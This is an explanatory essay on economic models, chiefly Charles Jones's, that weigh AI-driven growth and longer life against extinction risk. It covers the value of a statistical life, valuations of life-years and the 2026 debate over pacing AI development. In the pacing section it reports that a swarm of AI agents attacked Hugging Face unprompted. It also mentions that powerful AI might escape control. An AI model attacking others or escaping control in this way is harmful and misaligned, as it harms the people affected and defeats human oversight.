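# Longer life against extinction risk in the economics of transformative AI

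## The trade-off between longer lives and the risk of extinction

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would speed up economic growth and scientific research several-fold. It could make people much richer and, through new medicine, let them live much longer. A substantial number of AI researchers also warn that it could kill everyone. In a small literature, economists combine these possibilities in one calculation to estimate how large an extinction risk, meaning the probability that AI kills everyone, the benefits would justify.

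Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, gave the best-known answer in the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones imagined a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who wants to maximize total welfare and must choose whether to adopt a powerful AI. Adoption raises the growth of consumption per person from 2% a year to 10%, but brings a one-time, immediate risk of human extinction. Under a common assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value, the planner should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%.

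The reason is that the rich gain little from becoming richer, while an added year of life and a year lost to extinction are the same kind of thing. Jones found the size of the jump surprising. He also cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) interprets Jones's model as showing that explosive growth outweighs the danger only if extra income keeps its value unusually well as people grow richer, or if people can expect to live much longer.

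### The dispute over pace in 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. That estimate falls between the 4.9% and 29% cutoffs, so if Jones's planner believed it, the planner would refuse an AI that delivered only growth but adopt one that also halved mortality. The comparison is rough because Hinton's figure has no time period, whereas the planner faces the whole risk on the day of adoption.

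AI developers and politicians argued over much the same trade-off in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons included that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that in July a swarm of agents built by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He thought that spending an extra year or two on making the systems safe could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right about the benefits of AI, such a delay would also mean that some people die of diseases that AI would have cured.

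Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* that President Trump dismissed the call within days and insisted that AI would do "more good than bad". Trump's stated reason for refusing to "stifle" AI is the American lead over China, according to *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, an opinion piece in Talking Points Memo. Jones's model does not include rivalry between states, so a government that cares mostly about China would not find its answer there.

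Others in the dispute do put lives first, but they reach opposite conclusions. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has demanded an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) urges developers to commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public, which would leave less for AI that builds its own successors. It also calls for the president to direct the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, towards curing cancer before his term ends. If this worked, society could have much of the medicine without most of the danger, and Jones's trade-off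 would shrink. Jones treats growth, medicine and danger as one package because he suspects that an AI able to transform research is also the AI most likely to escape control. The column doesn't estimate how much medicine the less dangerous systems could deliver, so it does not show that the benefits can be separated from the danger.

### What people pay to avoid a small risk of death

To compare years of life with income, economists start from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life (VSL). It equals the amount a person will pay for a small cut in the risk of death divided by the size of the cut, which here is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million.

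The VSL describes choices about small risks, so applying it to a large one is extrapolation. Nobody in the example has put a price on certain death, and most of them could not keep paying at the same rate for larger risks, since removing a 50% chance of dying would cost each person $5 million.

Jones uses the VSL to estimate the value of a single year of life. He divides about $10 million, the value for a 40-year-old American, by the 40 more years that person might live, which gives $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what the average American consumes in it (6.25 before rounding). Jones writes this multiple as v(c), the value of a life-year to someone whose yearly consumption is c. With v(c) at 6, a person would give up about 6% of a year's consumption, or $2,400, to avoid a 1% chance of losing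 that year.

A multiple above one means that a year of life is worth more than everything the person buys in it. This is possible because the first few thousand dollars keep a person fed and housed, and so do far more good than the last few thousand. The multiple is v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the whole benefit of being alive for a year at consumption c, and u′(c) is the benefit of one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) values the year in terms of the last, least useful dollars, and a person would give up many of those for a year of life.

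Jones's division is crude in giving the fortieth year from now the same weight as the next one. If people discount future years at 3% annually, 40 years are worth only about 23 years in present terms. The same $10 million then implies about $430,000 a year, or nearly 11 times consumption. With that value in Jones's equations and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk for growth alone falls from 4.9% to about 2.9%. The acceptable risk with halved mortality falls only from 29% to about 27%, so the exact value of a year matters much more to the case for growth than to the case for longer life.

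### From the value of a year to an acceptable risk

Economists use utility to measure how good a year is for the person living it. Jones judges a gamble by its expected utility, which he calculates by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He sets the utility of being dead at zero. This choice of zero is arbitrary, but it means that a life worth living must have positive utility. In his calibration, a year at present American consumption has a utility of 6, compared with 0 for a year when nobody is alive.

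This choice means that a 10% chance that everyone dies removes exactly 10% of the expected value of the future, however good that future would have been. It also means that the planner counts only the lost years of life, not the end of human culture or of everything that people had hoped to pass on.

The curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling a person's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and when γ is 3, to an eighth. If γ is above 1, utility also has an upper limit, however much a person consumes. The figures of 4.9% and 29% both assume that γ is 2.

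The model represents length of life by the mortality hazard, m, the probability per year that a living person dies. Jones sets it at 1% without the AI. If the hazard is the same at every age, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so 1% a year gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and 0.5% gives 200. Jones chose round numbers that keep the mathematics short, though real hazards rise steeply with age and no country has a life expectancy of 100.

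Time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. At 1% a year, a good year of life 70 years from now counts for about half as much as one today. Deaths also reduce the number of people alive to enjoy the future, and births increase it. Jones therefore discounts the future at ρ + m − b, where m is the death rate and b is the birth rate. He sets ρ − b at 1%, without giving ρ and b separate values. The effective discount rate is then 2% a year without the AI and 1.5% if the AI halves mortality.

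With these pieces the planner can compare two futures. Call the total discounted welfare of the future without the AI U₀, and that of the future with it, provided humanity survives, U₁. If the one-time extinction risk is δ, adoption yields (1 − δ) × U₁ on average, because extinction contributes zero. The planner should adopt the AI when this exceeds U₀. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the value of δ at which the two sides are equal:

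δ* = 1 − U₀ ÷ U₁

If the future with AI were worth 25% more than the future without it, the cutoff would be 1 − 1 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. By the same formula, a cutoff of 4.9% means that raising consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year forever makes the future only about 5% better, so Jones's planner places little value on faster growth. Faster growth and halved mortality together make the future about 41% better. The planner still needs a separate estimate of how dangerous AI is (δ) to compare with the cutoff, and experts disagree widely about it.

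### The assumptions behind the result

Jones's figures depend on several assumptions that a reader could reasonably reject. He assumes that years of life and dollars can be measured on one scale, and that the prices people put on tiny risks also apply to enormous ones. Extra income must lose its value quickly; with γ very close to 1, the planner would accept a 35% risk for growth alone. Jones also assumes that medicine can double life expectancy, which he calls a large change, and that the fall in mortality is immediate, universal and permanent. Welfare includes people not yet born, and the birth rate stays the same however long people live. A 10% chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, although Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise and that their instinct could justify lower cutoffs. Finally, the risk is fixed, so neither waiting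 nor spending can reduce it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to the idea of a fixed risk and denies that building AI resembles a throw of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. Jones allows for this in his conclusion, where he says it may be best to delay the AI for as long as the risk can still fall. His cutoffs are meant for the point at which it can fall no further.

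## Measuring longer life and higher consumption on one scale

### Why national income leaves out longer life

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. If everyone lived ten years longer but produced the same amount each year, GDP per person would not change. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Health of Nations*, traced this omission to the definition of income that statisticians took from the economist John Hicks, which is the most that people can consume in a year without making themselves poorer. By that definition, two countries where people earn $20,000 a year have the same living standard, even if people die much younger in one of them.

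GDP includes spending on medicine, which rose from 5.1% of American consumer spending in 1959 to 15.3% in 1998. But statisticians measured medical output mainly by counting units such as doctor visits and hospital days, so a treatment that saved more patients in the same number of visits added nothing to measured output. According to Nordhaus, the figures for real output did not reflect the discovery of antibiotics at all.

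Usher (1973), in *An Imputation to the Measure of Economic Growth for Changes in Life Expectancy*, had tried to fill the gap almost thirty years earlier. He noted that the death rate of Canadian infants fell from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 50 between 1926 and 1968, and thought that perhaps no increase in goods and services would persuade people to accept the old rate again. To add such a change to national income, he needed a quantity and a price. He could use death rates as the quantity, but no statistical office publishes a price for them.

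Earlier researchers had valued a life by the earnings lost when a person dies. The method goes back to Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka, who worked for an insurance company. Usher objected that a man can use lost earnings to decide how much life insurance to buy for his family, but they have little to do with how much he wants to stay alive. The method also values the lives of housewives and old people at nothing. Usher instead asked what people would pay to avoid a small chance of their own death, which is the basis of the VSL.

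### From years of life to consumption

Usher defined the utility of a life of exactly t years as the sum of the utilities of its separate years. Because nobody knows in advance how long they will live, Usher measured a person's welfare as the expected utility over all possible lengths of life.

Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, rearranged this sum. Instead of adding up whole lives, he added up single moments of life, each weighted by the probability of still being alive to enjoy it. In yearly steps, with S₁ as the probability of being alive next year, S₂ as the probability for the year after, and so on, this gives:

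expected lifetime utility = u(c₀) + S₁ × u(c₁) + S₂ × u(c₂) + …

If consumption is the same every year, every term contains the same u(c). The probabilities then add up to the number of years the person can expect to live, T. Leaving aside time preference for the moment:

expected lifetime utility = T × u(c)

A person can therefore become better off through more years or through better ones. The consumption equivalent is the permanent change in consumption that would be worth as much to a person as a given change in length of life. Suppose a treatment adds ΔT years. The equivalent rise multiplies consumption by a factor λ that satisfies:

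T × u(λc) = (T + ΔT) × u(c)

When the gain in life is small, this simplifies to a rule that needs only the value of a life-year, v(c):

λ − 1 ≈ v(c) × ΔT ÷ T

The rule spreads the value of the added years over the years in which the person would receive the extra consumption. If v(c) were 1, a life 10% longer would be worth the same as 10% more consumption, and one could multiply yearly consumption by length of life. Nordhaus rejected that shortcut because he estimated v(c) to be well above 1. A simplified version of his calculation gives about $75,000 for a year of life in 1990, or 4.5 times consumption per person at the time. With future years discounted at 3%, it gives $162,000, or nearly ten times. Jones used more recent data and found similar multiples of about 6 and 11.

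Someone must also pay for food and housing in the added years. In Rosen's simplest case, a person lives on fixed savings, so living longer means spending less each year. An added year is then worth v(c) − 1 times a year's consumption, or five times in Jones's calibration. If the person earns as much as they consume in the added year, the multiple is six.

### What five more years are worth

Suppose a 40-year-old American consumes $40,000 a year and expects to live 40 more years. A new treatment adds five years, and the person's income continues throughout. With v(c) at 6, the simple rule gives 6 × 5 ÷ 40, or 75% of annual consumption. The five added years are worth about as much as an extra $30,000 in each of the next 40 years.

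However, five years is too large a gain for the simple rule, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The treatment raises lifetime utility by one-eighth, so matching it with higher consumption alone means raising the utility of each year from 6 to 6.75. That requires 112% more consumption if utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), and 300% more, or $160,000 a year in total, if γ is 2.

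With γ at 2, yearly utility cannot exceed 7 in this calibration. Extra consumption would have to raise yearly utility above 7 to match a gain of more than six years and eight months of life, so no amount of it would be worth as much to this person as seven more years.

The answer changes again if the person has to pay for the treatment. With γ at 2, they would give up at most 40% of their consumption to gain the five years, even though it would take a 300% rise to make up for going without them. The two figures are consistent because the consumption given up matters more to the person, unit for unit, than the consumption added. Nordhaus notes in general terms that the equivalent depends on whether the shorter or the longer life is the benchmark.

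Discounting at 3% a year lowers the simple rule's result only from 75% to 64%. The five years then count for about 1.4 years in present terms because they come at the end of life, but v(c) rises from 6 to nearly 11.

### The gains of the twentieth century

Nordhaus applied the simple rule to the United States from 1900 to 1995. He combined official life tables with figures for consumption per person and set the VSL at $3 million in 1990 prices. Between 1975 and 1995, with the age mix of the population held fixed, the yearly death rate fell by 2,249 per million people. At an average VSL of $2.66 million over the period, this decline was worth $5,980 a year to each person, or 40% of average consumption. Spread over twenty years, the gain comes to about 2% of consumption a year, while consumption grew by 2.0% a year.

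He repeated the exercise for earlier periods, valuing either the fall in death rates or the added years of life expectancy. The ranges below cover both methods and discount rates of zero and 3%.

| Period | Growth of consumption per person, % a year | Value of longer life, % of consumption a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1925 | 2.0 | 2.3–3.2 |
| 1925–1950 | 1.8 | 3.2–4.2 |
| 1950–1975 | 2.4 | 1.8–2.6 |
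| 1975–1995 | 2.0 | 1.6–2.0 |

Over the whole period, longer life was worth 2.2–3.0% of consumption a year, and consumption grew by about 2.1% a year. Counting longer life therefore at least doubles the measured improvement in American living standards.

The data on deaths are very reliable, but the dollar value placed on preventing a death is much less so. Nordhaus chose $3 million from estimates that ran from $0.6 million to $13.5 million, and halving that figure would halve the right-hand column. He also assumed that the value people put on safety grew at the same rate as consumption throughout the century. He suspected that it had risen faster, in which case the table overstates the early gains relative to the later ones.

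In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) used similar data to estimate how much the Americans alive in 2000 would pay for past improvements in health and longevity. They started from a VSL of $6.3 million, averaged over ages 25 to 55. They also counted the value of free time, which matters because much of the recent gain in life has gone to retired people. They estimated that a year of life is worth over $350,000 at around age 50 and less than half as much by age 80.

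American life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century. Murphy and Topel valued the gain at more than $1.2 million per person. The improvements after 1970 alone were worth $95 trillion to current and future Americans, and progress against heart disease accounted for about half of that. Health care spending, measured the same way, rose by about $35 trillion over the same period, so the net gain was about $61 trillion. The net gain was very uneven. For women over 65, the extra spending exceeded the value of the added years, although it may have improved their health in ways the calculation leaves out.

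Murphy and Topel estimated that a permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to Americans, and that a cure would be worth about $50 trillion. These figures exclude benefits to people in other countries, but also the cost of finding the treatments and giving them to patients.

### Comparisons between countries

Life expectancy has risen fastest in many of the poorest countries, so counting it alongside income changes the measured trend in global inequality. Earlier research had found no fall in income inequality between countries up to the 1990s. In *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005) studied 96 countries with more than 82% of the world's population and found that inequality did fall once they included longer life.

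A Population Reference Bureau table of their results compares the half of countries that were poorer in 1960 with the half that were richer. By 2000, income per person in the poorer half had reached $3,092, and the gains in life expectancy since 1960 were worth another $1,456 a year. In the richer half, income had reached $18,162, and the gains were worth another $2,076. The dollar value is larger in rich countries because people there can pay more. As a share of income, however, the gains were worth 47% in the poorer half and 11% in the richer half. Income plus the value of longer life grew by 4.1% a year in the poorer countries and 2.6% in the richer ones.

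In their working paper, Becker and colleagues also broke down the convergence in death rates between 1965 and 1995 by cause. Most of the convergence came from infectious, respiratory and digestive diseases, conditions present at or around birth, and causes that doctors had not clearly identified.

Charles Jones worked on this problem long before he applied it to AI. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into one measure of welfare, expressed as a consumption equivalent. The measure tracks GDP per person closely on average, but the two often differ a good deal for individual countries. Western Europe comes much closer to the United States in welfare than in GDP per person. In an early draft, Jones and Klenow found many African and Latin American countries further behind in welfare than in GDP per person, because people there die younger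 and incomes are less equal. Mortality mattered more than any other component they added.

The two studies' findings about poor countries are compatible because one measures change and the other levels. Poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in length of life, but people in many poor countries still die much younger. Jones and Klenow's measure uses each country's death rates in a single year and assumes that they stay fixed at every age, as their online appendix explains. This limitation would matter if AI transformed medicine, because the measure would reflect better medicine only as death rates fell.

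### How health and length of life raise each other's value

Curing one disease makes curing the next more valuable. A cure for cancer does little for someone who is about to die of a heart attack, so progress against heart disease leaves more people alive to benefit from a cancer cure.

With a constant mortality hazard, as in Jones's model, curing one disease adds more years of life if doctors have already cured others. Suppose the hazard of 1% a year consists of 0.3 points from heart disease, 0.2 from cancer and 0.5 from everything else (the split is invented). Curing cancer alone lowers the hazard to 0.8% and raises life expectancy from 100 years to 125. If doctors have already cured heart disease, life expectancy starts at about 143 years, and curing cancer raises it to 200, a gain of 57 years instead of 25. Real gains would be far smaller, because death rates climb steeply with age and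 other diseases soon kill many of the people whom a cure has saved.

Murphy and Topel found in American data that the fall in mortality between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further progress by 18%. This was partly because people had become more likely to reach the ages at which diseases threaten them, and partly because the population had grown. The increase was 22% for heart disease and strokes but only 7% for homicide, which kills many people while they are young.

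Better health in old age similarly makes survival more valuable. A treatment for Alzheimer's disease improves the last years of life, so it becomes more worthwhile to survive cancer and reach them. People with disabilities do not necessarily value their lives less. In Murphy and Topel's model, a lifelong disability reduces the benefit a person gets from money as much as the benefit they get from being alive, so they would pay as much as anyone else to live longer. Scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency had also found no published study in which ill or disabled people would pay less for a longer life.

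Medicine that slowed ageing itself would improve health and lengthen life together. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *All's well that ages well*, used American data to value such treatments and found that shortening the period of illness in later life is worth more than a further rise in life expectancy. But Ellison, Scott and Sinclair's draft of January 2021 adds that the gains from better health diminish unless people also live longer. Slowing ageing avoids this problem. In their estimates, slowing it enough to raise life expectancy by one year is worth $38 trillion, and slowing it enough to raise life expectancy by ten years is worth $367 trillion. The average value per added year is therefore almost as high for ten years as for one, whereas the value of added consumption falls quickly.

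For comparison, Murphy and Topel valued a 10% fall in deaths from all causes, which would add a little over a year to American life expectancy, at $18.5 trillion in 2004 dollars. Their figure counts only longer life, so part of the gap probably comes from the better health that slower ageing would bring. In *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, Scott, Ashwin and colleagues extended the work to a range of countries and found that one more year of life expectancy is worth about 4–5% of GDP every year.

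Jones's AI calculation includes only the fall in death rates. If AI also kept people healthy for longer, the benefits would be larger than he assumes and could justify a greater extinction risk.

### From small risks to large ones

All these measurements are based on people's choices about very small risks. Most of the evidence comes from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, where the added risk of death is roughly 1 to 50 in 100,000 a year, according to Nordhaus. Halving Jones's mortality hazard would remove a risk of 500 in 100,000 a year, which is ten times the top of that range, and an extinction risk of 29% is 580 times the top.

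The rate at which people trade money for safety may well differ between small and large changes in risk. The economist Trudy Ann Cameron argued in *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* that economists should stop looking for a single VSL, which she thought was especially misleading if that rate depends on the size of the change.

The models use the VSL to set v(c) at present consumption, then use the utility curve to work out how much consumption people would give up to avoid larger risks. With v(c) at 6 and γ at 2, a person would permanently give up 5.7% of their consumption to escape a 1% chance of immediate death, close to the 6% found by multiplying the VSL by the risk. They would give up 37.5% to escape a 10% chance and 75% to escape a 50% chance, whereas multiplication gives 60% and an impossible 300%.

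This removes the absurd results, but the figures for large risks now depend on a curve that nobody has tested at that scale. The formula also makes two assumptions that wage studies cannot confirm. It assumes that a 50% chance of death is exactly fifty times as bad as a 1% chance, and that the fortieth added year is as good as the first, apart from any discounting.

Economists have tried to check the large numbers against intuition. Nordhaus asked people to choose between 1948 health conditions with 1998 living standards and 1998 health conditions with 1948 living standards. Most either chose 1998 health or found the decision very hard, which is consistent with his estimates. Murphy and Topel imagined offering a 30-year-old man $1 million to accept the life expectancy of 1900, which was 11.3 years shorter for a man of his age. By their estimates, he would be nearly indifferent. These checks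 do concern large changes, but Nordhaus's poll was informal and both choices were hypothetical.

The problem is less serious for Jones's higher cutoff than for his lower one. For the higher cutoff, the planner weighs halved mortality against extinction. Both affect years of life, so an error in the value placed on a year largely cancels out.

### The level at which life is no better than death

The value of a year of life also depends on the level of consumption at which living is no better than being dead. Economists can set the utility of death at zero, as Rosen showed, because only the difference in utility between living and being dead affects a person's choices. But they must still decide how much consumption gives a living person a utility of zero. The higher that level, the less a year at present consumption is worth.

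Murphy and Topel tested several levels for a 50-year-old man earning $60,000 a year. With logarithmic utility, a year of his life is worth $360,000 if the level is 5% of his current living standard, which includes both goods and free time. At 10% the value falls to $276,000, and at 20% to $193,000. They chose 10%, with a curvature slightly above logarithmic, but knew of no formal evidence on the point.

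The usual reply is that the level of utility can be inferred from the value of a statistical life (VSL). How much people will pay for safety shows how much better they consider life than death, which gives the level once the curvature of the utility function is known. Murphy and Topel used this check when they matched their estimates to a VSL of $6.3 million.

In Jones's calibration with γ at 2, utility reaches zero at one-seventh of present American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, but billions of people live on less and do not behave as if they would be as well off dead. With logarithmic utility, the zero point is about $100 a year, which nobody could survive on. A modest change in curvature therefore moves the zero point from implausibly high to implausibly low, even though both versions assign the same value to a year of life for the average American.

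Rosen also found that someone consuming just above the zero level and living on fixed savings may appear to regard extra years as a harm, because the same money would have to cover more years. In Jones's calibration with γ at 2, this would apply to anyone consuming between about $5,700 and $11,400 a year. Earnings in the extra years can remove the effect. Murphy and Topel add that a person may sensibly live through a year of negative utility if better years lie ahead.

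These difficulties matter most for comparisons that include very poor countries, such as the work on global inequality. Jones's planner starts from average American consumption, where the VSL helps with measurement, and considers only futures in which people become richer. The calculation therefore never uses the lower part of the curve, but it could not simply be extended to the world's poorest people, who might gain the most from better medicine.

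## Why extra income buys so little risk in the standard model

Jones's planner starts from present American consumption, so the value of AI-driven growth depends on how much further utility can rise from that level. Utility cannot rise much further under the utility functions economists use most often.

### A utility function with a ceiling

Jones writes the utility of a year lived at consumption c as:

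u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

Here γ is the curvature, ū is a constant, and c is consumption relative to the present American level, so c = 1 today. If γ is 1, the function becomes ū + log c.

Economists who study saving or share prices usually leave out the constant ū, because it cancels when a person compares two futures in which they are alive. It does not cancel when one alternative is death, which has a utility of zero. If γ is 2, the second term of the function is −1/c, which is always negative, so without a positive constant even the richest life would count as worse than death. As consumption grows, −1/c shrinks towards zero and utility approaches ū. The same happens whenever γ is above 1, so the constant needed to make life better than death is also the upper limit on the utility of a year.

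The value of a life-year, v(c), follows from dividing u(c) by u′(c) × c. The benefit of one more unit of consumption, u′(c), is c^(−γ), which gives:

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1 ÷ (1−γ)

With logarithmic utility, v(c) is simply ū + log c. Jones chooses ū so that v(c) is 6 at present consumption, which requires a ū of 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. The formulas then give these values for richer people:

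| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 | v(c), γ = 1 | v(c), γ = 2 | v(c), γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 69 | 650 |

With γ at 2, a tenfold rise in consumption makes a year only 15% better, and no rise could make it more than about 17% better. Yet v(c) climbs from 6 to 69, because an extra dollar is worth much less to someone that rich, who would give up a great deal of money for another year. Doubling consumption is enough to raise the value of a life-year from $240,000 to just over $1 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, explains that people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

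### Health spending and dangerous research

Before Jones applied this function to AI, *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) used it to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their resources on health, from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In the model, a planner divides income between health care, which lengthens life, and everything else, which makes each year better. In the simplest version, the best ratio of health spending to other spending is v(c) times the percentage increase in life expectancy from a 1% increase in health spending. As people grow richer, v(c) rises and the planner spends a larger share of income on health, unless diminishing returns in medicine reduce that percentage faster than v(c) rises.

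With γ at 2, the optimal share of GDP spent on health rises above 30% by the middle of this century. Other assumptions put the 2050 share between 23% and 45%. With near-logarithmic utility, the optimal share gradually falls, because v(c) then rises too slowly to offset the diminishing returns to medicine.

The growth in actual health spending is therefore some evidence that γ is above 1. Expensive new treatments could also explain it, as could insurance that hides their cost from patients. Hall and Jones respond that health spending has risen as a share of income in virtually every advanced country, although these countries pay for health care in very different ways. They acknowledge that within the United States, health spending rises much less than proportionally with a person's income, but suspect that insurance conceals the effect by limiting people's choices.

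Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016, turned from medicine to dangerous technology. He called his first model a "Russian roulette" theory of growth. Each generation decides whether to do research. With a small probability π the research kills everyone in that generation, and otherwise it raises their consumption by a proportion g. Research is worthwhile, to a close approximation, if:

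g > v(c) × π ÷ (1 − π)

The left side stays the same as people grow richer. If γ is 1 or more, v(c) keeps rising, so some generation is eventually rich enough to stop gambling. If γ is below 1 and the constant is zero, v(c) never changes, so a gamble worthwhile for the first generation is worthwhile for every later one.

In a fuller version, researchers can also work on ideas that save lives, and growth in consumption slows without stopping. It might fall from 4% a year to 1% as scientists and other workers move into life-saving work. GDP growth does not slow in the long run, because GDP includes life-saving goods. Consumption growth slows if γ exceeds 1 plus the percentage by which death rates fall when health spending rises by 1%. Jones puts that percentage at about 0.3, so a γ above roughly 1.3 would be enough. The 0.3 is probably too high, because it credits health spending with the whole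 fall in mortality. The share of American research devoted to health rose from about 7% in 1960 to around 25% in 2007, which is the direction Jones predicts, though he notes that other causes could also explain the rise.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* opens with a model similar to the roulette model. An AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, and each year of use carries a fixed risk of extinction. The planner chooses when to switch it off, after which consumption stays at the level it has reached. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so the number of years measures only how intensively society uses the AI.

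Suppose the planner considers one more year of use. If δ now stands for the yearly risk, the expected loss is δ × u(c), and the gain is the growth rate g multiplied by u′(c) × c. Loss and gain both apply to everyone in every later year, so the size of the population and the discount rate cancel out. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

v(c) = g ÷ δ

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10. The planner runs the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, compared with six times today.

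| Curvature (γ) | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v(c) reaches 10 only when log c has risen by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. American GDP per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. The chance of surviving 40 years at a risk of 1% a year is 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, consumption has to rise by only 57% before another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

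If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side of the rule falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The planner switches it on only if the yearly risk is below 1.67%. At 1.5%, even the planner with logarithmic utility would stop after less than seven years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

Jones calls the 1% and 2% made up, and nobody can measure the danger of a future AI precisely enough to choose between them. The answer also depends on the value of a life-year. If future years are discounted at 3%, v(c) starts at nearly 11, and the planner would refuse the AI even at a yearly risk of 1%.

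### Faster growth and infinite consumption

The cutoff of 4.9% comes from Jones's second model, in which the planner takes the whole risk at once and growth then continues forever.

For growth at rate g and an effective discount rate R, total discounted welfare per person alive at the start is:

U = ū ÷ R − 1 ÷ [(γ − 1) × (R + (γ − 1) × g)]

The first term is the welfare of a future in which everyone enjoys the maximum utility from the first day. The second is the amount lost because people are not yet that rich. With γ at 2 and R at 2%, the first term is 350. Growth of 2% a year, the rate without the AI, leaves a loss of 25 and a total of 325. Growth of 10% leaves a loss of about 8 and a total of nearly 342. The risk cutoff is 1 − 325 ÷ 342, or 4.9% using the unrounded total.

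Ordinary growth thus achieves 325 of a possible 350 points, and no AI could add more than the remaining 25 by making people richer. Jones confirms this by letting the AI deliver infinite consumption immediately, an extreme form of what economists call a singularity. These are his cutoffs when the AI has no effect on death rates:

| Curvature (γ) | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
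|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Most of the drop in acceptable risk comes as γ rises from 1 to 2. Setting γ to 1.5 in the same equations gives cutoffs of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite consumption, so a modest difference in assumed curvature can double the acceptable risk.

The 7.1% is one-seventh times one-half. A jump from today's utility of 6 to the ceiling of 7 would justify a risk of one in seven if people would otherwise stay at today's level forever. But ordinary growth would supply half of that gain anyway, once later years are discounted, so the acceptable risk is half as large. A planner who gives more weight to the distant future gains less from reaching the ceiling early. If the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for infinite consumption drops to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discount rate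 does.

If γ is 1 or lower, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. Many people would share his reaction, but it is a judgement about which conclusions are acceptable, not evidence of how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer.

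### How fast the value of life rises with income

The best direct test of γ is the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. In this model, if consumption rises in proportion to income, the elasticity is γ + 1 ÷ v(c). For the average American, it should be about 1.2 with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), 2.2 with γ = 2 and 3.2 with γ = 3.

Most published estimates are lower. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries of the extra pay workers receive for risking death, and estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety. The average elasticity was 0.94 to 1.05, or 0.65 to 0.80 after controlling for other differences between the studies. It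 was about 1.0 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones.

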